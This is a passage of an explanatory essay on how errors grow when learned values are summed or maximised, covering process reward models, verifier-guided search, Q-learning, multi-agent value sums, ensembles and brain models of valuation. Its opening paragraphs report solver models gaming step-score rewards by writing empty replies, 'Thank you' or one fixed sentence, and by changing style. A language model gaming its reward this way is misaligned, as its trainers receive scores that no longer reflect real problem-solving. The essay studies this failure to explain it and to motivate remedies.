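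A solver can raise its lowest step score by leaving out anything that might be wrong. In the planning example above, the lowest score was −0.70 for the full attempt and 0.75 for the plan alone. Cheng and colleagues found that when step scores were the only reward, using the minimum delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, the solver began to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all, which received high scores. Adding rewards for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems stopped this.

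In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse with another scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They trained a small solver on problems from a difficult maths competition, using only the minimum step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the solver wrote the same sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It received the maximum reward but solved none of the problems. The solver could hardly solve these problems before training, so it had little chance of earning high scores by solving them.

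Rewarding only the last step's score also has a weakness, because a model can raise that score through style. Tiwari and colleagues did this with a different scorer, Skywork-1.5B. The average reward on new problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64, but fell to 0.47 when they reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. About 43 per cent of the gain therefore came from style, and accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4 per cent.

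Scorers can also miss different mistakes. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, the score from Qwen's scorer fell by an average of 0.78, while the score from Skywork's 7B scorer fell by only 0.15. The researchers suggest combining scorers with different strengths, which would help to the extent that the scorers' errors are independent.

### When adding up works

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which step was wrong, and a solver that never succeeds gets no guidance from it. Step scores give feedback throughout the solution. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, solvers trained with step scores reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent of the training steps needed with rewards for correct final answers alone. This speed-up depended on using the minimum step score, because training with the sum of the scores collapsed.

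Adding up step scores is appropriate if each score measures how much the step changed the chance of success. Suppose a solver has a 30 per cent chance at the start, and its chance after each of three steps is 50, 50 and 90 per cent. The steps score 0.2, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the total improvement, 0.6. The second step, which could be filler, adds nothing. If the scorer overestimates the chance of success after the first step by 0.1, that step's score is 0.1 too high and the next step's is 0.1 too low. These errors are negatively correlated and cancel in the total, which is affected only by errors in the first and last estimates.

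Some successful methods add up related rewards. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a model from another research group, averaged 48.9 on the same five benchmarks. Its training adds up *implicit* rewards, which the scorer learns from whether final answers are correct, and combines them with rewards for correct answers. The implicit rewards can be negative, so adding text doesn't automatically raise the total.

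*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applied implicit rewards to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Merging the step rewards into the reward for a whole attempt gave modest gains over ordinary training. Calculating the credit for steps and for the whole attempt separately before combining them gave larger gains.

### Searching with an imperfect scorer

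Search uses a scorer without training the solver on its scores. In *beam search*, the solver writes several possible next steps for each partial solution, and the program keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested this on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. A search of width 4 keeps four partial solutions and considers 16 candidates at each stage. The researchers ranked candidates by the score of the latest step or by *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable the text is to the solver itself. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they increased the width from 1 to 4:

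| Solver | Ranked by perplexity | Ranked by step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The step scorer still improved results at width 4, the widest search tested. The two drops with perplexity are within about one and a half standard errors, so they may be partly due to chance.

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the optimizer's curse. They assume that one candidate is correct, that its true quality is Δ higher than the others', and that the scorer's errors are independent with a spread of σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates rises as their number grows, and they estimate that it overtakes the correct candidate's average score at about

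n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²) candidates.

If Δ equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates. If Δ is three times σ, it is about 91.

Optimism becomes large at this limit, but searching more can still improve the choice, because a larger group of candidates usually contains more correct ones. Suppose a quarter of all candidates are correct, and Δ equals σ. One random candidate is correct 25 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring of four is correct about 45 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 about 64 per cent, even though 16 is well beyond the limit. Choosing from a larger group helps here because, when errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct, although the chosen score is still too high on average.

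A real fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the scorer consistently overrates some wrong solutions, or is much noisier on them. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* reports such a fall on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level maths problems. When a standard scorer picked the best of several complete solutions, accuracy fell from 43.6 per cent with 8 solutions to 29.5 per cent with 128. If one wrong solution in a hundred has a style that the scorer greatly overrates, 8 samples will usually not include one, while 128 probably will. With a scorer that also evaluated the steps in reverse order, accuracy fell only from 47.5 to 44.6 per cent.

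Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search guided by step scores with writing separate solutions. They counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was correct. On GSM8K, another set of school-level problems, beam search was more than 20 percentage points better when each method produced one solution. It was behind when each produced 16, and about 5 points worse at 32. On the harder MATH problems, it was nearly 30 points worse at 32.

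In most failed searches, the program had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. With a related kind of scorer, which predicts final success, this happened in 77 to 89 per cent of failures. The solutions that remain in a search often begin with the same steps, so they probably share mistakes, while separate solutions can fail for different reasons. But the comparison favours separate solutions, because it doesn't require anyone to pick the correct one out of 32.

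Small errors can also accumulate when a scorer guides a solver without picking the highest score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program should choose between two symbols, *a* and *b*, with equal probability at every step. If the scorer overrates *a* by 10 per cent, the program chooses it 52.4 per cent of the time. Over 400 steps, it writes about 210 *a*'s instead of 200, which is within the normal random variation of 10. Over 10,000 steps, it writes about 5,240 instead of 5,000, when the normal variation is only 50.

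One remedy is to let the program sometimes erase its latest step and try again. The same estimate affects the chances of entering and leaving a partial solution, so an error in that estimate cancels in the long run. The method produces the right mix of complete solutions if the scores for complete solutions are accurate. It outperformed simpler methods on tasks such as generating matching brackets and test cases for Python programs, but erasing and retrying steps takes extra computing time.

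### How current models use step scores

Researchers widely use step scorers for checking solutions, search and reinforcement learning, according to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026). Step scorers appear to be less important in training the best-documented reasoning models. To train its R1 model to reason in 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek relied mainly on fixed rules that checked final answers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company dropped step scorers early in the project because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, it was hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and the solver learned to exploit the scorer. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes similar exploitation of a model that scored whole answers for helpfulness, so avoiding step scores does not remove the problem.

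DeepSeek's newer models follow the same approach where possible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the model being trained also judges by written criteria. Other leading companies publish less about their rewards, so DeepSeek's practice may not be typical.

Step scores may be more useful for agents, which can take many actions before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. Recent methods often limit the reward an agent can get from extra steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, averages the step scores so that an attempt isn't rewarded just for being longer. *TRCA* (2026) gives each category of progress a fixed budget, and an agent gets the reward for major progress only the first time it meets a given condition.

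## Learned values in reinforcement learning and in the brain

A step scorer rates steps that a model has already written, but many learning programs have to value an action before most of its results arrive. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Suppose a warehouse robot moves one square at a time and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its charger. The value of a plan is the sum of the rewards along it,

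r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Q-learning*, a widely used method from 1989, the robot keeps an estimated value for every action in every situation, or *state*. After each move, it adjusts its estimate for that move towards

reward received + γ × highest estimated value in the next state.

All the later rewards therefore enter the sum as one learned estimate, which the robot uses because it is the highest available.

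### How an overestimate passes from step to step

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much this inflates the estimates. Suppose the next state has n equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε. On average, n random points divide a line into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest point lies n/(n + 1) of the way along. The errors cover a range of 2ε that starts at −ε, so the highest error averages

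c = 2ε × n/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The robot multiplies the next state's value by γ, so its new estimate is too high by γc on average. With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2ε, errors can't change the choice, and the average overestimate is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimates close to γc when a robot navigates in small steps, because many moves are then about equally good. They expected much smaller overestimates in games, which often offer few good moves.

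The overestimate becomes part of the estimate for the previous state, where the robot again takes the highest value and adds another c. In the worst case, this happens at every step. The estimated value k steps before the final move is then

γᵏ + c(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ),

although the correct value is only γᵏ. With c = 0.067, the formula gives these values:

| Steps before the final move | Correct value, γ = 0.9 | Learned value, γ = 0.9 | Correct value, γ = 0.95 | Learned value, γ = 0.95 |
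|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

When γ is 0.95, states look better the farther they are from the charger, so the robot has no reason to approach it. This happens whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), about 0.94 here. Without discounting, k choices would add kc to the estimate, so the overestimate would grow in proportion to the number of choices, as it did with the baker's market days.

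Thrun and Schwartz tested the idea on a simulated robot that had five possible moves and had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their most successful learning method failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no plan could earn more than 1.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but Thrun and Schwartz noted that real errors generally aren't. A neural network uses the same weights for many states and actions, so one badly set weight can shift many estimates. If it shifts every action in a state equally, the robot's choice there doesn't change, but the error still passes back to the estimates for earlier states.

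### Using one estimate to choose and another to value

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) proposed keeping two tables of estimates, A and B. After each move, the program picks one table at random to update. If it picks A, it finds the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but uses that action's value from B. If it picks B, it swaps the roles of the two tables.

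Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the errors in tables A and B are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of A's two estimates averages 1.20. Choosing the action with that estimate gives the better action 76 per cent of the time, so B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. This matches the average true value of the chosen action, so there is no optimistic bias. But it is lower than 1, the value of the best action, which is why double Q-learning can underestimate how well the program could do from a state.

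The method works only if B doesn't share the errors that led A to its choice. Van Hasselt therefore stressed that the two tables must learn from separate sets of experiences, though the program can use both to decide how to act. If the actions are equally good and the two tables' errors for the same action have a correlation of 0.5, half of the average overestimate remains. The baker got the same result when half of the variance in her errors came from brochures that she then reread.

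Modern programs usually replace the tables with neural networks. *Double DQN*, a method from 2016, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimator. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared the method's predictions with the scores it went on to achieve in 57 Atari video games. The predictions were too high in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. They attribute this overestimation to the close relationship between the network and its copy.

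They then trained two estimators that learned from each other, and varied how many layers of the network the two shared:

| Method | What the two estimators share | Overall score compared with Double DQN | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQL | All layers except the last | 31% higher | Lower than Double DQN in 42 of 57 games |
| DM-DDQL | Only the layers that process images | 32% higher | Generally lower than DDQL, often negative |
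| DN-DDQL | No layers | 23% higher | Generally the lowest, often negative |

The overall score averages the middle half of the results, after adjusting each game's score for how well people play it.

In these three methods, both estimators drew on the same store of past experience. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each its own store in 11 of the games, overestimation fell further, but DDQL's scores dropped slightly and DN-DDQL's dropped substantially. Separate estimators share fewer errors, but each has less data to learn from and can't benefit from what the other has learned. The most accurate values also didn't always produce the best play, perhaps because an overestimate does little harm if it doesn't change how the actions rank.

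### Adding up the values of a team

Some programs control a team of agents, such as robots, and estimate the team's value by adding up a separate value for each member. Each member can then choose its own highest-valued action, and these choices give the highest total. The calculation is fast, but the total includes any overestimate in each member's value.

*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier proof about teams of N agents. If raising any one member's value by 1 always raises the team's value by between l and L, the team's average overestimate is between lN and LN times one member's average overestimate. In a plain sum, l and L are both 1, so the team's overestimate is N times one member's. With five equally good actions per agent and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the summed overestimate averages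 about 1.16 for one agent, 11.6 for ten and 46.5 for forty.

A different formula appears in work by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*. They assume that every combination of the team's actions has its own independent error with a spread of σ. If each agent has A actions, the average overestimate is then at most

σ√(2N ln A),

which grows only with the square root of N. For σ = 1 and five actions per agent, the limit is 5.7 for ten agents and 11.3 for forty, well below the figures for a sum.

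The two results differ because their errors have different sources. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but a sum of their values contains only 50 separate errors. The search can pick a favourable error for every agent, and all ten add up. The error in a sum also has a spread of σ√N instead of σ. With this larger spread, the formula from Li and colleagues gives a limit that grows in proportion to N, which agrees with the earlier proof. Their square-root formula therefore understates the problem for teams whose values are added up.

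Training can also turn one agent's error into a shared error. Applied to a plain sum, the analysis by Yang and colleagues implies that when the target for the team's total is too high by Δ, a standard training step with learning rate α raises each agent's value by 2αΔ. With N agents, the total rises by 2αNΔ. For example, if one agent's error makes the target too high by 1, with ten agents and α = 0.01, each agent's value rises by 0.02 and the total by 0.2. The next target is computed from these higher values, so the overestimate can accumulate.

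Yang and colleagues reduce overestimation of a team's value by training several copies of each value network and using the lowest estimate from a random subset. They also penalise large weights in the formula that combines the members' values. Li and colleagues replace the highest team value with a weighted average of the values of the best joint action and those in which only one agent acts differently. Actions whose predicted effects are similar to those of the best one get more weight. Both methods reduced overestimation in tests that included battles in the video game *StarCraft*. But Li and colleagues' average is lower than the highest value even when the estimates are correct, so it can undervalue a good plan.

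### Ensembles that learn from a common target

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. If their estimates of an action's value differ, the program can treat that value as uncertain and subtract a penalty, such as the standard deviation of the estimates. This helps most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new.

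Each network's estimates depend on the target values it learns to match. With *independent targets*, each network uses its own estimate of the next state's value. With a *shared target*, the program combines all the networks' estimates of that value, subtracts the penalty, and trains every network to match the result. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that shared targets were more common and that they could make the penalty badly wrong.

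Suppose a plan has 25 steps without discounting, and at each step the networks make independent errors with a spread of 1. With a shared target, the program subtracts 1 at every step, or 25 in total. With independent targets, each network's errors add up separately over the whole plan, and the totals have a spread of only 5. The shared target is too cautious in the same way as the learner that added up a separate margin for each street on a route. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) found shared targets too pessimistic for a task in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, and used independent ones instead.

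Shared targets can also make a program too optimistic. Suppose a network fits a straight line to targets at positions 0 and 1 and uses it to predict the value at −1. Lowering the target at 1 tilts the line and raises the prediction at −1 by the same amount, so a penalty in one state can become a bonus in another. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations with randomly generated data, and the shared target produced such a bonus in 221 of them. Independent targets can't create a bonus, because the program subtracts the standard deviation only after each network has computed the value of the whole plan, and a standard deviation is never negative.

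Their method, which used separate networks and independent targets, did much better than earlier ones on difficult maze tasks. Ensembles that saved computation by sharing parts of a network did not match it. But even separate networks usually learn from the same records. If those records misrepresent an action, all the networks can give it nearly the same wrong value, as happened with the resampled models in the refugee simulation.

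### A model of how the brain values thoughts

In the late 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues proposed that short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual value, much like the corrections a reinforcement learning program makes. Many experiments have since supported the idea. They suggest that the brain learns values partly from its own predictions, but they don't establish how the brain values a plan made of several parts.

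In *Valence & Normativity*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) proposes a model in which one brain system, mainly in the cortex, generates thoughts, such as "I'm going to get up". Another, in the striatum, learns to estimate how good each thought is. Older circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can leave this estimate unchanged or override it, for example because of pain or hunger. The result is the thought's *valence*. The brain tends to keep and act on thoughts with positive valence, and to discard those with negative valence and try others.

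Byrnes suggests that the value of a thought is roughly a linear function of its parts. If somebody imagines a teddy bear on their bed, the thought's value is a kind of weighted average of their feelings about that bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things. The weights depend on what the person is paying attention to.

A sum and an average are both linear, but adding more parts chosen in the same way makes the sum's overestimate grow and leaves the average's unchanged. In the baker's season of 25 chosen towns, the sum of the estimates was too high by 38.5σ and their average was too high by 1.54σ.

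Some thoughts don't seem to fit the model. People may enjoy imagining a rival's defeat, even though the thought includes someone they dislike. Byrnes originally explained such cases by treating "my rival as somebody to defeat" as a separate concept with a positive value. In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote this passage to claim linearity only for the learned guess, which innate drives can override.

The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test. If either a new concept or an innate drive can explain an exception, people's choices can hardly refute the model. A better test would measure the brain's learned guess separately from its final verdict. Byrnes says there are neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons to expect the guess to be linear, but the passage doesn't give them.

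### Experiments on new combinations

People can value things they have never tried. In 2013 Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens scanned people's brains while they considered new foods made from two familiar ones, such as a jelly flavoured with tea. The results suggested that people imagined a new food by activating memories of both ingredients together. This is evidence that people use the parts to judge the whole, but not that they add up the parts' values, and somebody who likes both tea and jelly may still dislike tea jelly.

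More recent measurements concern combinations of actions. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of compositional control*, asked people to chase moving targets on a screen with a joystick. Many rounds had two targets, often worth different numbers of points. The researchers worked out how each person would move to catch either target alone, and modelled the actual movement as

w × (movement towards the more valuable target) + (1 − w) × (movement towards the other).

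A model in which people could pursue a mixture of two targets fitted behaviour better than one in which they pursued only one target at a time. Both the 50 healthy people and the 19 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains spent roughly 40 per cent of the time pursuing a mixture. In the patients, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex predicted large changes in the mixture, while activity in the orbitofrontal cortex appeared to reflect the targets' current values.

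Chericoni and colleagues provide good evidence that people combine separately controlled movements. The weights add up to 1, so the combination is a weighted average. But their experiment didn't test whether people value an unfamiliar plan by combining the values of its parts, and the brain could combine values differently from movements.

### When correct values give a wrong total

Even if the brain learned every separate value perfectly, adding the values could still mislead it. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, show this with an animal that makes two choices in a row and wants two kinds of juice equally. It learns a separate value for each juice and then averages them. The amounts below are made up but give the same results as their example:

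| Choices | Juice 1 | Juice 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Left, then down | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right, then up | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Right, then down | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

After going left, the animal can get at most 7 of the first juice or 3 of the second, so the separate values average 5. After going right, it can get at most 1 or 9, which also average 5. Left and right therefore look equally good, although the best the animal can achieve is 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right. Each separate value is based on the best later choice for that juice, but the animal can't go both up and down.

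This is an interaction between the components, like the one between two neighbouring markets when customers won't buy bread at both. It can make the total too high but never too low, because a single later choice can't do better for the combined goal than the best separate choice for each part. More experience with either juice wouldn't correct the total, since both values are already right.

Mahajan and Seymour propose that the brain instead maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from its default behaviour. Under this rule, it wouldn't take the highest value of the next state. It would use a smooth average that gives more weight to better actions:

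τ log(average of exp(Q/τ) under the default behaviour).

Here Q is an action's value, and τ (tau) sets how strongly the penalty counts. The brain would combine the values of different goals with the same kind of formula. Unlike the ordinary maximum, this formula gives the same result whether the brain combines the goals before or after looking ahead, so the combined values are correct for the combined goal.

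But that goal is no longer a plain sum of the two juices. With τ = 1 and equal weights, 7 of one juice and 3 of the other are worth log(½e⁷ + ½e³) = 6.3, which is closer to the larger amount than to the average of 5. The formula is a better fit for an animal that would be satisfied with plenty of either juice than for one that needs both. Mahajan and Seymour support the proposal with mathematics and simulations and argue that it could explain why dopamine neurons in different places respond differently. The evidence doesn't yet show that the brain combines values this way.

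### What would follow if people add up values

Suppose the baker has known the seaside only from happy holidays, and she overrates anything connected with it by 2 points. She imagines a new life with five seaside parts, including a shop on the harbour and a morning swim. The plan looks 10 points better than it is if her brain adds up the values of the parts, and 2 points better if it averages them. Either way, she is biased towards the seaside when she searches for an attractive plan. With a sum, she can also make the plan look better by thinking of more seaside details, much as a solver can raise its score with filler steps.

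This is a group error, like her misjudgement of a supplier. Thinking carefully about each detail may not remove it, because she would use the same learned feeling to value both the harbour shop and the morning swim.

The argument depends on several steps, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Dopamine activity resembles the errors in learned value predictions | Measured in many experiments |
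| People combine movements towards separate goals | Measured by Chericoni and colleagues |
| People use memories of familiar parts to imagine a new combination | Supported by brain scans |
| The learned value of a thought is roughly linear in its parts | Hypothesis from Byrnes |
| The brain keeps thoughts with high values and replaces the others | Hypothesis from Byrnes |
| The plans people choose are overvalued on average | Inferred from the two hypotheses and the presence of errors |
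| Parts that involve the same concept share an error | Inferred, not measured |

The last two inferences don't require an exact sum. If people choose by noisy learned values of any kind, they will usually overvalue what they choose unless the brain shrinks its estimates correctly. Linearity affects how the error grows with the number of parts and how far a mistake about one concept spreads. None of these experiments measured how much people overvalue their real plans.

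### When outcomes can correct the values

Experience can correct overestimates. If the baker opens her shop and hates it, the seaside will appeal to her less. A learner that closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the outcome on each trial has about 35 per cent of its original error left after ten trials. Overestimates should be easier to correct than underestimates, because people try plans that look good and avoid those that look bad.

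Correcting the estimated value of one plan may lead the learner to another overestimated plan. Suppose ten plans are equally good, their estimates have independent errors, and a single trial reveals a plan's true value. On average, the highest estimate is 1.54σ too high, the next is 1.00σ too high and the third is 0.66σ too high. The learner will try an average of five overestimated plans before every untried plan looks worse than those it has tried.

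Adding up parts can speed up this correction, because one outcome changes the learner's estimates for every plan that contains the same part. A few wet weeks in a rented cottage could lower the baker's estimates for all her seaside plans. But if she learns only that a whole plan was disappointing, she doesn't know which part made it so. She may think less of swimming when the problem was the rent, and she would need experience of different combinations to find out which it was.

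Learning by acting in the world doesn't guarantee accurate values either. Double DQN learned by playing the Atari games and still overestimated in 56 of them, because it corrected each estimate towards a reward plus another estimate. Thrun and Schwartz suggested relying more on the rewards that actually follow, which reduces the error from later estimates but makes the learner wait longer for each correction.

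A plan that nobody carries out produces no outcomes to correct its estimated value. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that an offline program can't correct its value errors by interacting further with its environment, and a person has the same problem with a career they never begin. Other experiences may correct the estimates of some parts, but not of an effect that occurs only when the parts are combined. A person may also face a major decision, such as whether to emigrate, only once. The outcome may correct their estimate, but only after they have acted on it.
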